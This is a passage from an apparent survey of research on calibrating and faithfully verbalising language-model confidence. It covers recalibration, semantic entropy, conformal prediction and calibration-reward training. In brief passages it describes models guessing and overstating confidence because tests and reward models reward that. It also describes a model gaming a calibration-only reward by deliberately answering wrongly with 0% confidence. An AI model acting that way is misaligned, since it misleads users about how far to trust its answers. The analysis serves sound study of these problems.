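Most tests of faithfulness don't change anything inside the model. They compare how sure a reply sounds with some measure of the model's uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced a widely used score for this:

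F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(A_n) − conf(A_n)|

Here N is the number of statements in the reply, dec is how decisive statement A_n sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. Researchers usually estimate conf by sampling more replies and counting how many are consistent with the statement, so it is a form of sampling agreement. The score falls if a model hedges about something it consistently repeats, or sounds certain about something it often contradicts.

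*MetaFaith* (2025) illustrates the method with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the claim about his profession has a decisiveness of 1 and the claim about his birth year has a decisiveness of 0.6. If further replies always agree about his profession and give 1961 in 90% of cases, F = 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85, whether or not he was born in 1961.

A model that always sounds certain would score well if it usually gave consistent answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that researchers correct for this by grouping replies by internal confidence before averaging, so that each level of confidence has the same weight in the resulting score, cMFG. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

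Those scores are less impressive than they look. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounds completely certain gets 0.5. A model that gives every statement a decisiveness of 0.5 gets 0.75, because it is off by 0.25 on average. This second model would beat the leading models without distinguishing between statements. cMFG should therefore be reported with a measure of correlation, just as calibration should be reported with a measure of discrimination.

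### Reasoning models

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. They scored the decisiveness of individual steps and compared it with three measures of internal confidence. The first used token probabilities, and the second combined them with activations. For the third, they restarted the model from the same point ten times and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

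The three measures gave different results for the same text. Across steps, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with the token-probability measure, 0.21 with the combined measure and 0.16 with the sampling measure. Gani and colleagues note that token probabilities depend on the surface form of the text, so the 0.45 may partly reflect wording. Their faithfulness scores also depend on how they scaled each measure to between 0 and 1. For token probabilities, they divided the raw value by 8 and capped the result at 1.

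To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two assistants with versions of the same models further trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the retrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote more phrases of hesitation and self-correction, and its average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence on the combined measure rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89, and its faithfulness score dropped from 0.82 to 0.53.

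Phrases like "wait, let me check" may not be reports of uncertainty. A model may write them because they lead to a useful check, however confident it is in the previous step. The finding is also compatible with the better calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval, because that test compared a final number with the facts.

According to Gani and colleagues, *MetaFaith* found that ordinary chat models used more faithful language when told they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. When Gani and colleagues gave reasoning models a similar prompt, accuracy improved but average faithfulness hardly changed.

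### Thirty models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared numerical confidence ratings, rather than phrases, with the probability each model gave to its chosen option. Thirty open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families completed eight classification tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

When the researchers averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the measures to agree on individual questions. The 0.48 correlation also came partly from mixing two groups of models, because models with post-training tended to score higher on both measures than those without it. Among the models with post-training, the correlation between the averages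 was about zero.

The researchers describe stated confidence as a lossy channel because some of the information inside the model doesn't reach the user. If a model writes 9 or 10 after almost every answer, its ratings can't show small differences in internal confidence. Models with more varied ratings showed higher correlations, but their ratings also tended to be further from the token probabilities. So spreading out the scores can improve their order without making the numbers accurate.

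For two tasks with free-form answers, the study used semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread across different meanings. Stated confidence matched semantic entropy better on trivia than on questions about a conversation, where the right wording depends more on context. The measure is coarse because it was based on only five samples per question.

Stated confidence may report something inside the model even if it correlates only weakly with token probability. Token probabilities explained only a tenth of the variation in Gemma's ratings, yet changing the activations at one line break could raise or lower those ratings. A high correlation would not prove faithfulness, because an easy question could raise both token probability and stated confidence without either influencing the other.

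## How can scores be corrected without retraining the model?

The steering repair in the previous section needs access to a model's activations. Most users see only answers and scores, but they can still correct the scores if they know how often similar claims turned out to be true.

### Recalibration

To recalibrate scores, the user collects claims with known answers, fits a map from raw scores to the observed share of true claims, and tests the map on fresh claims. For System A, the map replaces 0.9 with the observed share, 0.7, and leaves 0.6 unchanged. As the earlier table showed, this lowers the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225. The reduction of 0.02 equals the miscalibration term in Murphy's formula. AUROC stays at about 0.555 because the same ten claims still have the higher score.

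The third step is needed because a map almost always looks accurate on the claims used to fit it. If seven of ten claims are true, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a corrected score of 0.7 could be far off for the next hundred claims.

The method above, which replaces each score with the observed share, is called histogram binning. It needs many claims at every score. Two other methods fit a curve to the score's log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), which are zero at 50% and positive above it. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

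Temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number, T, and values above 1 pull scores towards 50%. Unlike the sampling temperature described earlier, it changes only the score, not the answer. For System A, a T of 2.6 corrects 0.9 to 0.7 but also lowers 0.6, which was already accurate, to 0.54. Platt scaling is a logistic regression that fits two numbers, multiplying the log-odds by a and then adding b. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.31, it corrects 0.9 to 0.7 and keeps 0.6 at 0.6.

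Isotonic regression, a third method, assumes no formula. It finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. If only five of System A's 0.9 claims had been true, it would give all twenty claims a score of 0.55 rather than rank the 0.9 claims below the others.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares these three methods on the stated confidence of 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Shen tested each model on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA (whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions), then fitted the maps on 200 questions from each test and evaluated them on the rest. The table shows averages over the 22 combinations of model and test.

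| Method | Average ECE | Effect on the order of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.343 | |
| Temperature scaling | 0.122 | None |
| Platt scaling | 0.055 | None, if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | 0.051 | Can create ties |

The detailed results don't fully support Shen's statement that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case and always beat temperature scaling. Both methods slightly worsened the calibration of the model that was best calibrated to begin with, and temperature scaling had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Platt scaling in six of the 22 cases.

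The large failures of temperature scaling occur because it can't move a score from above 50% to below 50%. Dividing positive log-odds by T leaves them positive. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right. If all its scores are above 50%, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.276. Shen measured an ECE of 0.283 after temperature scaling and 0.060 after Platt scaling.

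Temperature scaling's good reputation comes from results on classifiers, and the method is more limited when applied to stated confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective method, citing 2017 results on classifiers by Chuan Guo and colleagues. A classifier that chooses among many categories has a probability for each, and a high temperature can push the top one far below 50%. A stated confidence is a single number about two outcomes, right or wrong, so temperature scaling can't lower it below 50%. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, temperature scaling reduced a small Llama model's ECE on trivia from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008.

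None of these maps adds information about individual claims. If a map is strictly increasing, any cut-off on the corrected scores selects the same claims as some cut-off on the raw scores. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of Shen's science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509. Its corrected scores were close to its actual accuracy on average, but they were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

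Once scores are corrected, a user can choose a cut-off based on the accuracy they need and compare scores from different models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses such comparisons to estimate which model is more likely to be right about a particular problem. Correction can also change the wording of a reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) estimates how confident a reply sounds, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling, then looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected level and uses them to rewrite the reply.

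### Multicalibration

A map can improve scores more if it also uses the subject of the claim. The earlier system gave 0.8 to every legal and geography claim. A single map would leave those scores unchanged, while separate maps would give 0.6 to the legal claims and 1 to the geography claims. The Brier score would fall from 0.16 to 0.12, and AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.81, because the separate maps add information about the subject that the original scores lacked.

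Multicalibration extends this to many groups at once, including groups that overlap. It requires

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p, claim in g) = p

for every score p and every group g on a chosen list. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models.

Correction is harder when groups overlap. A question about the date of a court ruling belongs to both "law" and "dates", so lowering the scores for law can make the scores for dates less accurate. The basic algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time. It rounds all scores to a grid, finds the combination of group and score with the largest error (giving more weight to larger combinations), and shifts those scores by the average gap. It repeats this until every remaining error is below a tolerance α, which takes fewer than 4/α² iterations.

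Language model prompts don't come sorted into groups, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking a model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Someone still has to choose which groups to include, and philosophers call a version of this choice the reference-class problem.

More groups also mean fewer claims in each. With 20 groups and ten score levels, there are 200 combinations to check. Some may contain only a handful of labelled claims, so the algorithm can fit chance patterns. One remedy in the paper is to correct together all the claims in a group that score at or below a given level, so that each correction uses more data.

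### Semantic entropy

Sampling the model again is another way to get information that a single score lacks. Semantic entropy goes further than sampling agreement because it uses the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps. They sample ten answers to a question, group those that imply each other, and calculate

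SE = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of meaning C. Without access to token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(C), and this version performed about as well.

In the *Fight Club* example, answers split 40, 35 and 25 among three directors have an entropy of 1.08, and complete agreement has an entropy of 0. Entropy can distinguish cases with the same sampling agreement. Suppose half of the answers name Fincher, so sampling agreement is 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if the other half all name Coppola, and 1.84 if they are spread evenly over ten other directors. But entropy isn't a probability, so converting it to a percentage still requires a recalibration map.

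Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, with older models such as LLaMA 2. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a predictor trained on labelled answers. Semantic entropy needs no labels, and the trained predictor got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

The method requires about ten extra answers per question, plus comparisons between them. Long texts take more computation. For biographies, the researchers split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

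### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy is designed to detect confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right mutation in one run and a wrong one in the next. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, perhaps because it learned a common misconception.

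Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all agreed with the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on such errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This poor result follows almost directly from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The errors that remain in better models may therefore be harder to catch by sampling.

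Other tests show weaknesses in semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for it on TruthfulQA. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that in long answers, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed an earlier fabrication than for the first fabrication. For instance, once a model has invented a university for someone, it may give the same false degree fairly consistently across samples.

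Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, using the same weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same maths problem matched rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. The chance rose in all ten such comparisons. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, and on the main maths test, taking the majority answer corrected about the same fraction of the remaining errors either way.

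A second model may help detect errors more than further samples from the first. Tan and colleagues found that, among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. They therefore trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer, which improved error detection for all four models they tested. This method requires labelled answers and access to activations.

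### A comparison without training

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that anyone can get through a text interface. The researchers gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then dropped one because its answer was disputed. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, then replied to a second request for the probability that the answer was true. The researchers also drew three more answers and counted how many matched the original.

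| Model | Score | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| | Stated on a second request | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| | Agreement of three samples | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| | Stated on a second request | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| | Agreement of three samples | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

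Stated confidence did much better here than in most of the older studies. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so replacing a few questions could change the AUROC considerably. The comparison also puts sampling agreement at a disadvantage. Three samples allow only four possible scores, and the software matched answers against lists of accepted wordings, whereas semantic entropy would compare their meanings.

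All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging sample agreement and stated confidence produced no statistically reliable improvement for either model.

DeepSeek's second-request score is a good candidate for recalibration. It averaged 77.6% when the model was right 90.9% of the time, so its Brier score was worse than the 0.083 that always reporting 90.9% would get. But it separated right answers from wrong ones well, and a recalibration map could raise the scores without losing that separation.

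The researchers also had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims with a confidence score for each. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Confidence averaged 91.9% for supported claims and 83.0% for contradicted ones. Five errors are too few to estimate calibration, but they show that a false claim in a long text can have a high score.

### Conformal prediction

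Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged and chooses a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to remove doubtful claims from long answers. Suppose a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th president. Five further answers all support the claim about the presidency, but only two support the claim about Idaho, which therefore scores 2/5. Any cut-off above 2/5 is safe for this answer because it removes the false claim.

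To set a cut-off for future answers, a person checks every claim in n calibration answers and finds the lowest safe cut-off for each answer. The software sorts these n values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 answers and α = 0.2, (51 × 0.8) is 40.8, so the software takes the 41st value. It then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off. The guarantee is

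Pr(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. This holds if, for example, the questions are a random sample from one pool and the same model answers them all. The new answer's lowest safe cut-off is then equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions. The chance that it is among the lowest 41 is 41/51, or 80.4%, and in all of those cases the chosen cut-off is safe.

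Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks. For short biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For maths problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the cut-off would then have to remove nearly every claim. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. If 30 of 100 answers are empty and 80 of the 100 count as true, only 50 of the 70 non-empty answers are true, or about 71%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore recommend also reporting the share of non-empty answers and the accuracy of those alone.

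High targets also need more data. A target of 99% requires at least 99 calibration answers. With only 50, the formula selects the 51st value, which does not exist, so the software must delete every claim. Even with plenty of data, a model that is often wrong will lose most of its output. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that when the error rate is far above the target, any method that makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed must abstain often.

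Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of score that may keep more of the true claims. A small model judged whether a reference text supported each claim. On biographies, this matched or beat the confidence scores of much larger language models. They report that gpt-oss-20b needs more than 100 times as much computation as their method, but their own table of computation implies about 29 times as much. The method needs a reference text that covers the claim.

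### When the questions or the model change

All of these corrections assume that future claims resemble the ones in the calibration set. Suppose that half of the claims System A scores at 0.9 are easy and true 90% of the time, and the other half are hard and true 50% of the time. These scores should be corrected to 0.7. If the model stays the same but users ask harder questions, so that 80% of the claims scored at 0.9 are hard, only 58% will be true, and the corrected score will be 12 points too high.

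In Shen's results, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.97 on science questions to 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated 90% would become about 91% at the first temperature and 56% at the second. Shen also chose cut-offs that kept the error rate within 20% on the science questions, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit there, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

A new model version or a new prompt can also invalidate a map. When Chen and colleagues used claims written by GPT-4 to set a cut-off for Qwen3-4B, the share of fully true answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in maths. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set raised the share again but left many more answers empty.

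The relationship between a score and correctness can even reverse when a model's settings change. Althoubi found that, in an 8-billion-parameter model, a higher token probability for the answer predicted correctness with reasoning turned off but error with reasoning turned on. A calibration map fitted with reasoning off would therefore give the highest scores to the least reliable answers when reasoning is on.

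Regular checks can catch such changes if someone keeps labelling a random sample of new claims. Software can also keep adjusting a conformal cut-off as verdicts arrive, but it cannot respond to a change before then.

### Scores bunched on a few numbers

Recalibration gives answers with the same original score the same new score, so it cannot distinguish between them. If a model writes "95%" after almost every answer, recalibration can at best replace 95% with the model's overall accuracy, which produces System B. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and test. Isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

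Temperature and Platt scaling also can't use a stated confidence of exactly 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. The software has to replace it with something like 99.9%, and the choice of replacement can affect the fitted map. When many claims share the same score, a conformal prediction cut-off has to keep or remove them all together. Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties in their agreement scores with GPT-4's stated confidence, which helps only if that confidence carries some information about whether the tied claims are correct.

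### Claims without an answer key

Recalibration, multicalibration and conformal prediction all need past claims that have been judged correct or incorrect. Forecasts can eventually be judged this way, but a disputed interpretation of a treaty or a new scientific hypothesis may never be. Semantic entropy can still flag unstable answers to such questions, but nobody can check what error rate a given entropy corresponds to without knowing which answers were correct.

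When some questions have no known answers, a common approach is to fit the correction on questions that do and apply it to the rest. But the two sets of questions differ. Questions with answer keys tend to be about well-documented facts, which models have probably seen often in training. A correction fitted on trivia could therefore make scores for obscure or unsettled claims look far more trustworthy than they are.

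Existing answer keys also contain mistakes. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so software marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. After the researchers checked every answer marked wrong, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%. They did not check the answers marked right, so they could find only mistakes that had counted against the models. In the biography test, an AI judge initially labelled 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, but the researchers overturned 15 of those labels. A recalibration map based on the judge's labels would have lowered the scores of many correct claims.

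## Can a model be trained to report its confidence accurately?

The methods in the previous section correct scores after a model has produced them. Developers can also train the model to state more accurate scores, but ordinary training often makes them less accurate.

### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options A to D on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy, but afterwards they did not. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, software gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

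*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models are well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Pretraining uses log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model gave 80% to continuations that occur 60% of the time, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so pretraining tends to close such gaps. The usual rewards in reinforcement learning don't correct miscalibration in this way.

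Some rewards encourage overconfidence. Many developers train a separate reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. Even a wrong answer therefore tends to get a higher reward if the model states 95% confidence in it.

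Developers often train models on questions with checkable answers by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63.0% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as for a model with that accuracy that wrote "100%" after every answer.

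"Beyond Binary Rewards" concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Calibration did get worse on six question sets that weren't used for training, where accuracy hardly changed and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. But on HotpotQA, the training dataset, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 points while confidence was already so high that it had little room to rise.

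### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Most tests would encourage this kind of guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and never scores less than abstaining, and even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

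Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its instructions could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false statements. The researchers argue that developers end up training models to guess because they compete on such tests. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

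Grading only the answer explains why a model would guess instead of abstaining, but not why it would then report 95% confidence instead of 40%. The confidence score doesn't affect the grade, so the model has no incentive to exaggerate it or to make it accurate. Overconfident scores must have another cause, such as the bias in reward models.

The paper's proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. As with the Behavioral Alignment Score, answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, which the paper misprints as 2. The misprint would change the best decision for some answers. With a 70% chance of being right, answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average under the correct penalty, but +0.1 under the misprinted one.

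Stating the threshold matters because, if the penalty is hidden, a bold model would do best under some penalties and a cautious one under others. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Evaluators could check whether it adjusts by measuring its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, without asking for a confidence score. Models failed to adjust in this way in the penalty experiment described earlier, so new test instructions would help mainly by giving developers a reason to train models to do so.

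### Rewarding honest scores

Damani and colleagues add the confidence score to the reward. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about the question, answers it, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

This is correctness minus the Brier penalty. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected penalty derived earlier gives an expected reward of

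p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the most on average, p², by stating a confidence q equal to p. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the correctness term, the model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, while accurately reporting 70% confidence would bring an average penalty of 0.21. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration allow this. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0, but an answer with some chance of being correct scores higher on average if the model reports its confidence accurately.

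Log loss can't simply replace the Brier penalty, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. With log loss, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would score 0, which is higher. A larger reward for correctness would limit the problem to less likely answers but never remove it.

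The table shows the results for HotpotQA and the average over the six other question sets. The method in the third row adds a separate model trained to estimate whether each answer is correct.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
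| Correctness reward plus separate model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA while losing less than one point of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that wrote "62%" after every answer would have scored about 0.235. RLCR's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the average token probability of answers from the model trained for correctness did so slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72.

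The reward had a larger effect than the written discussion of uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the discussion.

### The starting-range problem

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and scores clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers.

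Suppose a model writes score i with probability π_i. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards that score is

π_i × (u_i − J)

where u_i is the expected reward for score i and J is the average over all the scores the model might write. Take an answer with a 40% chance of being right, and a model that writes "95%" in 99 runs out of 100 and "40%" in the other. The honest score earns 0.30 more, but the push towards it is only 0.003. If the model wrote each score half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

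The actual training also rescales rewards within each group of responses, which the proof leaves out. But when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the scores did stay concentrated on a few common values. The model mostly moved its responses between these values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Between an easier and a harder maths test, accuracy fell by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

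The paper also reports that discrimination did not improve during this training, but in its final results, average AUROC across eight maths tests was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, comes before reinforcement learning. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. The model answers each training question 50 times, and software replaces the confidence in each response with a target:

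target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that were right) + ½ × z

If 20 of the 50 responses are correct, those 20 get a target of 0.7 and the other 30 get 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the success rate. The model answered many questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of examples at each target value so that the model would practise writing the whole range of values.

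Starting RLCR from this model reduced the average ECE on the maths tests from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. CalibSFT also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods for training confidence, and average accuracy rose slightly.

### The failed Gemma experiment

A much smaller experiment shows how the choice of training examples can ruin this kind of fine-tuning. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered a plan to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. The number of correct answers set each question's confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

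The plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. After fine-tuning, AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the share of near-maximum scores rose slightly. The registered rules required stopping the project after this result.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which added many examples with a 5% target. AUROC rose to 0.774. With the same targets shuffled between questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching targets to questions. But this second experiment was not part of the registered plan, used one model and one random seed, and still needs replication.

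The rescued model almost always reported its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it reported 5% and 77.1% of the time when it reported 95%, so the scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones but still needed recalibration.

Accuracy was almost the same with the filter (49.6%) as without it (49.7%), so removing the filter did not cause the loss of accuracy. CalibSFT addresses the concern behind the filter more directly by training confidence on all responses, but reasoning and answers only on the correct ones.

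The Gemma paper describes its training targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers rather than matching ones, so they require an answer key. If a model repeated the same error ten times, its sampling agreement would be high, but its target here would be 5%. A user therefore could not get the reported AUROC of 0.999 for this signal by resampling. The paper also gives the improvement in AUROC as 0.168, while its table implies 0.220, and does not explain the difference.

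### New subjects and long answers

Calibration learned in training transfers only partly to new subjects. A model trained with RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. When Damani and colleagues sampled several competing answers to the same question, their confidence scores added up to about 100% on HotpotQA. On other question sets the totals were often higher, though at most one answer could be right.

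Wang and colleagues found a similar drop after training on maths. On eight sets of general questions, RLCR had an ECE of 0.31 alone and 0.18 after CalibSFT. The combination had a Brier score of 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.248 from giving every answer a confidence of 46%, the model's overall accuracy. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning worsened discrimination on these questions, reducing AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

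Fine-tuning on examples can also damage other abilities. Damani and colleagues added a short fine-tuning stage before RLCR on maths. This gave the best calibration on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

The Gemma model's training seemed to transfer surprisingly well. On MMLU, which was not in its training data, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli treats the accuracy gain as tentative because fine-tuning changed the format of the answers. The control with shuffled targets can't resolve this uncertainty, since software could read only 66 of its 498 answers.

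All three studies trained and tested a single score for a single checkable answer, so their results are weak evidence about calibration on long answers. A biography may contain 30 claims, some true and some false, and one score for the whole text wouldn't show which to doubt. Training a model to score each claim would require judging whether each one is true, and mistakes in those judgments would affect what the model learns.

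### Scoring well without discriminating better

A model can earn much of the calibration reward by lowering its confidence on every answer. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Under RLCR, writing "100%" every time earns an average of 0.20 per answer, writing "60%" every time earns 0.36, and reporting each answer's actual chance earns 0.45. The model can therefore get nearly two-thirds of the possible gain without telling the two kinds of answer apart. Lowering every score further, to 40%, would reduce the reward to 0.32. The reward thus discourages scores below the model's average accuracy, but training may stall with the model giving that average for every answer, much as Wang and colleagues observed.

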